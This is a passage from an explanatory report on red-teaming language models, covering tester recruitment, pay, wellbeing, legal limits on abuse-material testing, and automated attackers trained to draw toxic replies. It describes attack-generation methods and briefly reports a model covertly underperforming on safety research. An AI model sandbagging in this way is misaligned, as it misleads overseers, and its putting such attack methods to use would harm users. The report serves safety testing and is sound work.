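Group members were stricter than outsiders, and they also objected to different things. They more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's hateful statement, and more likely to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. A developer that used only outsiders would therefore find fewer failures and a different mix of them.

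There is no independent way to tell which side was right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult targets have the better claim to judge it, and that a majority vote can hide their view. Their argument is partly moral, so more ratings couldn't settle it.

### Can a few people speak for a group?

Lived experience matters most for offences that other people don't notice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that marginalised users may worry about misgendering, cultural erasure or coded hate speech, which formal testing rarely covers. All 22 dataset makers and users they interviewed had a background in computer science, which may explain why such concerns get left out.

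Recruits may be too few and too unusual to represent anyone but themselves. STAR had 313 participants, all living in the United States. Based on the percentages Weidinger and colleagues report, about six were non-binary, five Jewish and four Muslim. Four American Muslims can't speak for Muslims in Indonesia, and they may well disagree with one another. People willing to read abuse for pay may also be unusually hard to offend.

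Having only a few raters is a particular problem when they find nothing wrong. If a third of a group would find a remark demeaning, two raters picked at random from that group would both accept it 44% of the time, while six would all accept it 9% of the time. STAR began with two raters per conversation.

The objection is a good reason not to let a few recruits declare an output harmless, but developers should still consider what they notice. If one tester explains that a seemingly friendly remark repeats an old insult, other people can check the explanation. Developers should recruit several people of different ages and backgrounds from each group, and record their reasons along with their ratings. Simulated people aren't an adequate substitute. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) used invented personas to vary its attacks and found that they fell far short of real experience and could be stereotypical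 themselves. Taking part may harm real recruits, however. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) found increased distress among South Korean testers red-teaming for stereotypes about their own group.

### Screening, training and calibration

Screening should depend on what the developer needs from its testers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic chose testers for a campaign on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A language model scored applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. Such an application may pick out persistent attackers, but it wouldn't show whether someone recognises a caste insult. STAR relied on people's own descriptions of their race and gender in a voluntary questionnaire, which is probably the only decent way to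 collect that information. Developers would learn more about applicants' language skills from a few trial messages than from a claim of fluency.

A company can also recruit testers from among its users. One outsourced tester in *Organization Matters* said his firm sought out "high-quality users" and placed them among its professional testers as attackers. These recruits know how people use a product, but a firm that picks the most aggressive ones will learn less about accidental offence.

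Training usually means a briefing, some examples and practice. *Organization Matters* cites a study by Dominique and others in which prompt templates helped inexperienced people perform better. Feffer and colleagues (2026) found higher attack success rates when instructions included examples, and lower rates when they included explicit definitions of harm. Developers should still define harm, since a tester without a definition may spend hours on outputs that the policy allows. Testers may also copy the examples they are given. Practice on one set of examples, followed by free attempts on other subjects, would reduce the copying.

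Calibration means getting people to apply the rules in the same way, usually by having them judge the same outputs and discuss their differences. Developers publish little about how they do it. It is necessary because people can read the same instructions differently. This caused some of the disagreements among STAR's raters, for example over whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule. The developer can settle that question in advance with a few worked cases. It should be more careful about training everyone to agree on whether a remark demeans a particular group, since that could remove the differences in judgement that it recruited members of the group to provide.

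## Paying testers and protecting them from harm

How a developer pays its testers affects what they look for, how long they spend on each attempt and how easily they can stop when the work upsets them.

### Pay by the task and by the hour

On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid testers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, which would earn them at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. Testers earned the same whether or not the model misbehaved, so they could raise their hourly earnings only by working faster, as some did by reusing a template. A tester who used a template to finish six sets an hour would earn $45 to $57 an hour, while one who spent 20 minutes on each conversation would earn $4.50 to $5.70.

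| Way of working | Conversations per hour | Time on each | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets an hour | 10 | 6 minutes | $15 to $19 |
| Six sets an hour, using a template | 30 | 2 minutes | $45 to $57 |
| Slow and careful | 3 | 20 minutes | $4.50 to $5.70 |

The developer pays $1.50 to $1.90 for each of these conversations, but a careful tester earns a tenth as much as one who uses a template.

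Paying testers by the hour removes the reward for hurrying. Anthropic paid its testers on Upwork $20 an hour. It consulted people who had worked on protecting staff from harmful material at large technology companies, and they recommended paying for time because strict quotas make the work more stressful. But hourly testers are paid the same even when they are idle, so somebody has to check what they produce.

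Hourly pay can cost more per attempt, but wages were a small part of Anthropic's red-teaming costs. A tester who makes four careful attempts an hour at $20 costs $5 per attempt, about three times the Mechanical Turk rate. Ganguli and colleagues put the crowdworkers' pay at $60,000 or more, and estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. On those figures, doubling everyone's pay would have added at most about 10% to the total.

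Paying per task does less damage when software assigns a new rule and a new target for each conversation, as in STAR, because testers cannot reuse one template for all of them. It works poorly for open-ended searches.

### Bonuses for failures

A developer could instead pay a bonus for each failure a tester finds, much as bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting faults. Testers would then have a reason to drop templates that don't work, but also to avoid anything difficult. Suppose the bonus is $5, and the model fails in 40% of attempts to get crude jokes and 2% of attempts to get coded slurs. An attempt at a crude joke then earns $2 on average, and an attempt at a coded slur earns 10 cents. Testers who need the money will collect crude jokes, and the developer will learn very little about slurs. The attack success rate will also go up without any change in the model.

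A bonus also gives testers a financial interest in whether their attacks are judged successful. Anthropic's testers rated their own success, which was reasonable because their pay didn't depend on it. With a bonus, someone else would have to do the rating, and any borderline insult could lead to a dispute over pay.

Paying only for distinct failures discourages copies, but the developer has to define "distinct", and testers will tailor their attacks to the definition. If it means different wording, they can paraphrase. If the developer uses software to compare conversations and pays for the unusual ones, they can pad an old attack with unrelated small talk. If it means a different target, they can aim one template at eight groups and be paid eight times. The developer may sometimes want this repetition, since it shows whether the model treats all eight groups equally badly.

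The developer could count failures as distinct only if they have different underlying causes, but then somebody has to diagnose each cause before testers get paid, and a tester can still split one discovery across several reports. Paying only the first person to find a failure makes testers hide what they know from one another.

An hourly wage with a small bonus for new ideas would avoid most of these problems, if the person awarding the bonus has read a whole batch of attempts. The bonus should also reward well-designed attempts that the model handled properly, because the developer needs to know about those too. This recommendation is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment comparing pay schemes.

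### Salaries, reputation and unpaid work

A salaried tester still gets paid for a week spent on an idea that doesn't work. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that employees usually have secure jobs, but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request or raise concerns in public. They also argue that companies don't reward employees for linguistic, cultural or historical knowledge. If managers mostly praise clever technical exploits, a tester has little reason to spend a month learning how people in one region insult those in another.

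Outside experts sometimes work for other rewards, which Gillespie and colleagues list as "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights". (API credits pay for use of the developer's models.) Working for reputation probably leads testers to look for spectacular failures, because a screenshot of a chatbot praising a dictator will impress more people than careful evidence that the chatbot gives women duller jobs in stories.

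Unpaid events can bring in people whom companies rarely hire. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023, which the organisers made accessible to children and people who couldn't program. But volunteers need free time, and they depend on the developer to give them access and act on what they find. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. A sense of mission may keep people working at a hard task, but it isn't a good reason to leave them unpaid.

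### Outsourcing and shortcuts

Using contractors in several countries makes it harder to identify the workers and enforce their rights. The best-known pay dispute of this kind involved people who labelled text rather than tested models. Perrigo (2023) investigated the case for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. According to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to a Kenyan outsourcing firm in November 2021. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) cites TIME's figure of $1.32 to $2 an hour for the labellers' pay.

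OpenAI used the labels to build a tool for detecting toxic text. The labellers read existing abuse, whereas a tester has to think of ways to produce it. Their case is still a warning for red-teaming, because a developer could outsource red-teaming to the same kind of firm on the same terms. Anthropic's Upwork rate was at least ten times as high, though wages and living costs in the two countries differ greatly.

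Contractors may also take shortcuts that the developer can't see. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media, that firms had dismissed several contractors working on OpenAI's models for using AI to do the work. One contractor shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

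These contractors evaluated answers, and there is no indication that they red-teamed anything. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one project in which contractors read real users' prompts, summarised what each user wanted and then rated ChatGPT's replies. But testers face much the same temptation, particularly when they earn more by finishing faster, because a language model can write 50 attempts while a person is still thinking about the first. Developers sometimes use models as attackers deliberately, so attempts written by a model aren't worthless. The harm comes when a developer mistakes one model's output for evidence of what 50 people would try.

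This is hard to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained tells the people who check contractors' work to judge the overall pattern instead of using AI-detection software, because the software is unreliable. Signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and finishing very quickly. Honest people can show all of these, so a developer that relies on them should give anyone accused a chance to explain how they worked.

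Better pay wouldn't solve the whole problem. The dismissed contractor told Cox that they "felt no joy in the work". Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst ones to sabotage the training. A tester who felt the same way could mark harmless outputs as failures, and the developer might never notice.

### What the work does to testers

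As well as reading abuse, testers often have to imagine themselves as the abuser, work out what that person would ask for, judge the result and repeat the process. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries risks beyond those of content moderation, where people review material made by others.

Pendse and colleagues base part of their case on a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions wrongly. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only through text. Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews in which testers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves.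 None of this shows how common such harm is among testers.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues measured what happened to testers who red-teamed for prejudice against their own group. The testers were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, known by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. Graduates of these universities face the stereotype in job interviews and even in dating. Outsiders can miss the prejudice because it passes for a fair judgement of merit.

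The researchers excluded seven of the 117 volunteers whose answers to a trauma questionnaire showed signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling. They chose 20 of the other volunteers as testers. Each tester received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and would have received the full amount even if they had stopped early.

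After a short lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, the testers had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express prejudice against jibangdae graduates. Most chose ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They also answered questionnaires immediately before and after the attempts.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, from 0 to 100 | Up | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
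| Negative feelings | Up | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Up | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for their group | Down | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

(The last two effect sizes follow from the test statistics that the researchers report.)

The effect size here is the average change in distress divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied between people. An effect of 1.08 is large. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people would feel more distressed after the task than before it. The estimate comes from only 20 testers, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.6.

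The evidence that testers came to think less of their group is weaker. The p-value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten comparisons of this kind, the chance that at least one would pass that threshold by luck is about 40% if the comparisons were independent. The clearest declines were in how testers thought other people valued the group and in their sense of being worthy members of it. Their private opinion of the group didn't clearly change.

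Individual self-esteem fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues describe it as stable, but a study of 20 people would often fail to detect a moderate fall.

Testers described more mixed reactions in the interviews than in the questionnaires. One said that the chatbot's prejudice felt like the whole world speaking, because its training data reflects society. Another felt hurt by the answers and proud of having produced them. When the model refused to demean them, some testers were both relieved and disappointed. The one tester whose attempts all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the model agree that he was inferior. Five of the 20 testers had reactions, including a pounding heart and fear about the future, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

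Yet most were willing to take part again, and 14 thought 45 minutes was too short. Many reported a sense of agency. They had turned painful experiences into expertise and felt they were helping to protect others from the same treatment. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers should also count safe answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed even when a model doesn't insult them. A bonus for each model failure would make this problem worse, since testers would earn extra every time a model demeaned them.

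The study had no control group, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of attacking a prejudice against oneself from the effect of any 45 minutes of unpleasant, tiring work. Nor did they follow the testers afterwards to see whether the distress lasted. They took the second set of measurements before a guided breathing exercise and a debriefing, which may have eased the distress. But the trauma screening probably excluded some of the people who would have reacted worst. The results are good evidence that this work can cause distress at the time, but they provide little evidence either way about lasting harm.

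Anthropic's testers seem to have fared better. Ganguli and colleagues report, based on surveys and informal feedback, that the testers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, the published ratings come from people who reviewed finished conversations, not from the 324 testers. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 forms. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for feeling ashamed and 1.73 for feeling attentive. An average of 0.31 could come from 15 forms marked slightly upset or from about four marked at the maximum. Answering was optional, and the surveys would have missed anyone who quit before the first one.

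These results are compatible with the South Korean ones. Anthropic's testers could choose their topics and so avoid abuse aimed at people like themselves, while the Korean testers had to confront it. People can also enjoy a task that distresses them, as several of the Korean testers apparently did.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most of the available safeguards for testers come from other jobs. Pendse and colleagues borrow theirs from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Kim and colleagues used several safeguards at once without comparing them, so it's unclear from their study which ones worked.

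Informed consent starts with a specific warning about what testers may see. Kim and colleagues gave one in the recruitment notice and went through the consent form aloud before each session. But people can't always predict how they'll react, so the right to stop matters at least as much. Testers are less free to use that right if they lose pay by stopping. A tester paid only for a complete set of five conversations could lose as much as $9.50 by stopping after the fourth.

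Letting testers choose their topics is another simple protection. Anthropic told its testers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. However, testers might all avoid the worst subjects. When software assigns the targets, a developer can let testers reject any target without giving a reason, then offer the rejected target to someone else or record it as untested.

Previews protect the people who judge outputs. Anthropic showed its reviewers a short extract from each conversation and let them skip any they didn't want to read. Reviewers will probably skip the nastiest conversations most often, which makes a model look better than it is unless the developer counts the skips.

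Content moderators sometimes shrink pictures and videos or turn off the sound. Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that showing images in greyscale reduced the burden on moderators without impairing their judgement, whereas heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. Greyscale would be a poor choice for testing how a model depicts skin colour, though, and it would not make slurs in text any less readable.

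Breaks limit how much abuse a person takes in at once. Anthropic suggested that testers go for a walk, have tea with a friend or switch to less harmful tasks. At $15 to $19 an hour, a 15-minute break costs someone on piece rates about $4 to $5, so developers should pay for breaks. They should also set a maximum session length, because enthusiastic testers may not stop on their own. Conflict photographers similarly compare distressing images to radiation and watch for signs of too large a dose, such as drinking more or missing deadlines.

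Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers could use a separate username or computer profile for their attacks, and discuss afterwards how the work affected them. Actors do something similar when they use rituals to leave a role behind and then talk about how it felt to play the character. These measures cost almost nothing. Their value for testers is unproven, but the problem they address is plausible, since some actors have come to confuse a character's thoughts with their own.

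In a study of content moderators that Pendse and colleagues describe, talking to colleagues and having mental health services available were each associated with lower distress, but using the services was not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help, which could hide a real benefit. Moderators in other studies avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising them or thought their employer would find out. Contractors may have no health insurance, and one moderator had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

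An unused counselling service doesn't prove that nobody needed it. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about the DEF CON event, whose organisers took the fact that nobody had used the on-call therapists as a sign that the event was safe. Counsellors should be independent of the developer and keep what they hear confidential. Well-being surveys should also be independent and confidential, or they can feel like another form of workplace surveillance.

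Peer support looks promising, but the evidence for it is also only a correlation, and less distressed people may talk to their colleagues more. Anthropic gave its reviewers a shared chat channel where they could talk to each other and to the researchers. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk had no such channel, because Anthropic limited the review work to people on Upwork with whom it had a closer relationship. Non-disclosure agreements can isolate testers further, so a developer can state in the agreement that testers may talk about how the work makes them feel, as long as they don't reveal the attacks.

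### When a test can be a crime

Most offensive content that testers get a model to produce is unpleasant but legal, whereas producing child sexual abuse material may be a crime. In a red-teaming campaign, testers normally get a model to produce an image, save it as evidence and send it to a colleague for judgement. If the image is illegal, these steps can count as making, possessing and distributing it.

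Such an image can still cause harm even if no real child is involved in the session. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that people can use this technology to create abuse images of real children, including children they know. It adds that a larger volume of such material could make real victims harder to identify.

According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), criminal liability had prevented UK developers from testing whether their safeguards against child sexual abuse material worked. The government proposed to let "authorised testers" do so. Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, reported that these would include technology companies and child safety charities, which could examine models before release. Hanson (2025), in *Letter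 from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, called the change a "technology testing defence". It would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent, so it is relevant to testing for sexual content involving adults too.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the Act takes effect, but testers shouldn't rely on that date alone, because different parts of an Act can start at different times. Section 255 governs when this Act's provisions come into force. Before any testing, a developer needs legal confirmation that the defence is in force and that the testers are authorised. A UK defence also wouldn't protect a contractor from prosecution in another country.

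Companies in the United States seem to have less protection. In its guide *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026), the industry group Tech Coalition still described legal limits on what companies could generate, possess or evaluate. The group asked policymakers to help create laws that allow clearly defined testing, which suggests that companies don't yet have a general exemption.

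The guide recommends testing with lawful substitutes, chosen with advice from legal and child safety experts. For example, a team could check whether a filter blocks a written request without connecting the filter to an image generator. This shows whether the filter works on that request, but not what the generator would have produced.

A lawful test can produce illegal material by accident. The Tech Coalition says companies must report such material to NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. The coalition has created a standard form that identifies the material as coming from red-teaming, so investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect or victim who doesn't exist.

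Before they start, testers need to know whom to contact and what to do with output that could be illegal to keep or share. They are usually told to save every failure and share it with the people who will judge it, but doing so with this output could expose them to prosecution.

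## Running the sessions with people and with models as attackers

A session with a human tester begins with a briefing, which should explain what to do with illegal output. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's briefings may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the most important risks, how to use the testing software and how to write up the results. Describing the safeguards saves time, since testers who know that a filter catches slurs won't keep typing them. But ordinary users don't get this description, so developers should leave it out when they want to know what those users would encounter.

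The testing software also affects what people try. OpenAI has let testers use the finished product, connect to the model through their own code, or work on a special platform that can show several outputs side by side. The finished product gives the most realistic conditions, and connecting through code lets testers send prompts in bulk. People can explore more freely in a chat window than on a labelling screen, which steers them into set tasks but produces more orderly data.

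### One session, step by step

Anthropic's 2022 campaign used a chat window with a few extra questions. Imagine a tester who wants to find out whether the model will demean older workers. Under the procedure that Ganguli and colleagues describe, her session would go like this:

1. She reads a warning about upsetting content and agrees to take part. The instructions ask her to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation.
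2. She writes a short description of her plan, which might be to ask for hiring advice and lead the model towards claims that older people can't learn.
3. She sends her first message. The model produces two answers, and she picks the more harmful one.
4. She carries on for about four turns, choosing between two answers each time. The researchers set no strict limit, but most conversations lasted between one and four turns.
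5. She rates her success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).
6. She starts again, usually on a new topic, until she has finished five conversations.

The software doesn't show the tester which of the twelve models she is attacking, so she can't give up early on one she expects to behave well.

To encourage testers to stay on one topic, Ganguli and colleagues asked them for a plan. The researchers later used the plans to check whether some models had faced more harmful aims than others, and found that this didn't explain their main results. A plan also helps later readers of the conversation tell whether the model did what the tester wanted or failed in some other way.

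Testers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. They considered about 35% of their attempts successful, and their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more zeros than fours.

### Why show two answers?

Because a model's answers vary, a second answer gives the tester another chance to see a failure. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of breaking the policy, the chance that at least one of the two does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 5%, the second answer nearly doubles the chance, to 9.75%. When *p* is 50%, the chance rises only to 75%. Over four turns at 5% per answer, getting a second answer on each turn raises the chance of seeing at least one failure from about 19% to 34%.

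Showing a second answer helps less when prompts differ a lot in how often they work. If half of a tester's prompts always worked and the other half never did, a second answer would add nothing. Showing two answers therefore helps most with occasional failures, which testers are also most likely to miss.

Each choice also produces a training pair for the preference model. A pair can be useful even if neither answer breaks the policy, because one may still be ruder than the other. But a tester choosing between two polite refusals may pick at random. Ganguli and colleagues say their method would work with any number of answers, and they showed two to keep the task simple.

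Two answers give testers twice as much potentially abusive text to read. They also make the attack success rate higher than users would experience, since a user normally sees one answer. A developer that wants both training pairs and a realistic rate can have the software pick one answer at random and count failures only in that answer.

### The written record

OpenAI usually asks its testers to document their findings in a set format. Reports commonly include the prompt and output or the whole conversation, the kind of problem, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The notes are especially important for offensive content, because another reader may not recognize an insult until someone explains it.

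A record should also let someone else repeat the attack. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for online shopping. They wanted to know what testers had covered, how they had reached each finding, and whether an attack still worked after a repair. For a chatbot, this means saving every turn, the exact model version and settings, and the instructions given to the tester, most of which a screenshot of the final insult leaves out.

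Detailed records carry risks. Anthropic found 916 attempts to get personal information, and used software to remove possible addresses and identity numbers from its data before publishing it. The model had made up at least some of the addresses. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that a record of a little-known attack can help people who want to misuse a model, so developers need to control who can read it.

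### What made testers more successful

Crowdworkers trying to provoke the Facebook chatbot often started by swearing at it. This rarely helped the researchers, because existing classifiers caught obvious profanity. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote new instructions that suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead.

They then used logistic regression to separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of practice, persistence and the particular chatbot. This method estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The multipliers below follow from the coefficients they report.

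| Factor | Unsafe bot reply, as judged by other people | Unsafe bot reply, as judged by the tester | Unsafe message from the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 1.21 | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| Each later position in the conversation | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Each further session | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Each session in the tester's eventual total | 1.06 | 1.11 | No clear effect |

With the new instructions, testers wrote fewer unsafe messages and got more unsafe replies. The increase in unsafe replies was larger when the testers judged them than when other people did. If 10% of replies had been unsafe before, the new instructions would have raised this to about 18% by the testers' judgement but only about 12% by other people's. Testers who have just asked a delicate question may take offence at the answer more easily, which would explain some of the difference.

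Another of their results, however, seems to favor offensive messages, since the bots replied offensively to about a third of those and to only 12.9% of safe ones. But the safe messages include small talk as well as probing questions, so 12.9% probably understates how well a good question works. Offensive replies to safe messages also matter more, because a polite user could get them by accident and a filter on the user's messages wouldn't prevent them.

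Testers did better later in a conversation. Each conversation had 14 messages, seven from each side, and the odds of an unsafe reply rose about fivefold between the bot's first reply and its last. If 5% of first replies were unsafe, about 22% of last replies would be. Xu and colleagues think that testers were learning the particular bot's weaknesses. This is plausible, but some of the increase may have another cause, because the testers' own messages also became more offensive as the conversation went on, and these bots often copied what people said to them. Either way, a campaign that stops after one or two turns will miss failures that a longer conversation would reveal.

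Practice over several sessions helped more slowly, and after ten more sessions the odds of an unsafe reply were roughly 50% higher.

The workers who kept coming back were also better from the start. Xu and colleagues looked separately at first sessions, before anyone had practised, and found that each additional session a worker went on to complete was associated with about 10% higher odds of an unsafe reply in the first. Early success may have encouraged people to return, or persistent people may be better at the task. A developer that allows repeat sessions will therefore collect failures more efficiently, but more of them will come from the same few people.

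### How the wording of instructions changes the result

Xu and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues reviewed the instructions in 38 exercises with human testers and 190 works on automated methods, then tested some of the differences. They found that instructions vary in thirteen ways.

| Feature | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Subject | From any harmful behaviour to one named risk |
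| Length | From one line to several hundred words |
| Examples | From none to complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | From none to a detailed list with criteria |
| Expertise | From no requirement to licensed professionals |
| Target | From a chat window to a system that can take actions |
| Rules of conduct | From forbidden actions to orders to ignore ethics |
| Roles | From one job to separate attacking, judging and reporting |
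| Evaluation | From a yes-or-no flag afterwards to scores during the attack |
| Form of the report | From free text to a fixed template |
| Time | From thirty minutes to two weeks |
| Timing | From everyone together to each person separately |
| Incentives | From pay and prizes to appeals to help make AI safer |

Instructions for people usually start with a goal and often state what testers must not do. Models used as attackers are usually given a role, such as expert attacker, and are often told that no ethical limits apply.

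For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, all written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, naming each harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were the general category, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 versions.

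An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts for each version. The first drafts didn't work, so the researchers used a standard method to have it revise its prompts over several rounds. They ran 22,500 attacks in total against five models, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored the replies out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
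|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The experiment had no human testers and didn't test for offensive content specifically, although psychological harm comes closest. The result for definitions may be particularly hard to apply to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a refusal, but a person who reads the same definition is unlikely to refuse and may just have a clearer idea of what to look for.

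The findings on examples and definitions are also observational. The researchers varied only the type of harm and the level of detail, while examples and definitions came with the original instructions. The averages imply that about two of the five sets of instructions had examples and about two had definitions. Anything else those sets had in common could explain the differences. Even if examples made no difference, the two sets with examples would be the two most successful about one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to choose two sets out of five. Having twenty thousand attacks doesn't solve this problem, because they all come from the same five sets.

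The evidence on detail is stronger because the researchers controlled how detailed the instructions were, but the effect depended on the type of harm. More detail made attacks less successful for physical harm and harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%, and the middle level had the lowest, at 16.0%. A developer testing for insults can't assume either pattern will hold.

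The four features in the table together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in results. Feffer and colleagues emphasise that the type of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. That is a good reason to publish the instructions along with a success rate, though the effect may mostly be due to some harms being easier to elicit than others, rather than to the wording. Their main findings held when they repeated the work with a leading commercial model as attacker and as target.

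### Using a model as the attacker

A model can write thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few, and nobody has to imagine being an abuser. Perez and colleagues worked out the basic approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, describe its main stages:

1. The researchers ask an attacking model to write prompts that are likely to draw toxic replies.
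2. They send these prompts to the target model, and a classifier scores each reply for toxicity.
3. They give the attacker some of its own prompts as examples, favouring those that drew the most toxic replies, and ask for more.
4. They can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, so that prompts with high scores become more likely.

According to Ganguli and colleagues, this work started from the conversations that Xu's crowdworkers collected. Among other things, it identified groups of people whom a chatbot discussed offensively.

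In the last stage, training tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

*R*(*y*) − *β* *D*(*π*, *π*₀)

Here *y* is the target's reply and *R*(*y*) is its toxicity score. *D* measures how far the attacker, *π*, has moved from an ordinary language model, *π*₀, and *β* is the weight on that distance. The second term keeps the attacker's prompts close to natural language. Without it, training could reward gibberish that happens to draw toxic replies from the target.

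### Why success alone leads to repetition

Once the attacker model has found a few prompts that work, it can get a high score by repeating them, because the formula doesn't reward it for finding new ones. Giving human testers a bonus for every failure they find creates the same problem.

Increasing *β* makes the prompts more varied but less effective, because it keeps the attacker close to an ordinary model that may not be good at attacking. Hong and colleagues instead added two rewards, one for unpredictability in the attacker's writing and one for novelty compared with all the earlier prompts. They measured how much a new prompt resembled earlier ones by counting shared runs of words and by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together.

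Suppose a familiar attack scores 0.9 for toxicity and a new one scores 0.7. Training on toxicity alone would favour the familiar attack. If a penalty for resembling earlier prompts subtracts 0.4 from the familiar attack's score and 0.1 from the new one's, the totals become 0.5 and 0.6, and training favours the new attack until it too becomes familiar.

In the first experiment, the attacker added a few words to the beginning of a film review and tried to get the target to continue it with something toxic. Both models were versions of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic replies as an attacker trained only to draw toxic replies, and its prompts were much more varied. Against models that follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies than the other attacker and its prompts were again more varied. It also got toxic replies from a version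 of Meta's LLaMA 2 that had been extensively trained on human preferences to avoid them.

Hong and colleagues also tried a rival method that rewards the attacker for getting varied replies from the target. It produced less varied prompts, since an attacker can get different replies by repeating the same prompts.

A curiosity-driven attacker still depends on the classifier that scores the replies. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless reply, the attacker learns to produce more replies like it. If the target politely repeats a stereotype and the classifier misses it, the attacker gets little reward. A prompt can also count as new because of its wording or subject even if it exploits the same weakness as earlier prompts. Somebody therefore needs to read a sample of the conversations, including low-scoring ones.

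A model attacker may also refuse to attack or do the job badly. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacker's step-by-step reasoning because it led to refusals. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. That is a reason to check a model attacker's effort. Developers can do this by running the attacker against an older model whose failures they already know. If it misses most of them, its failure to find problems in the new model is little evidence that there are none.

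### Giving the attacker a persona

Another way to vary the attacks is to tell the attacker whom to imitate. *PersonaTeaming* adds a persona, who may be an expert attacker or an everyday user, to an existing method that rewrites harmful requests using set categories of risk and styles of attack. The software can also invent a persona for each request. A language model then rates how well the new persona and the current one suit the request, and the software keeps the new one unless it scores lower.

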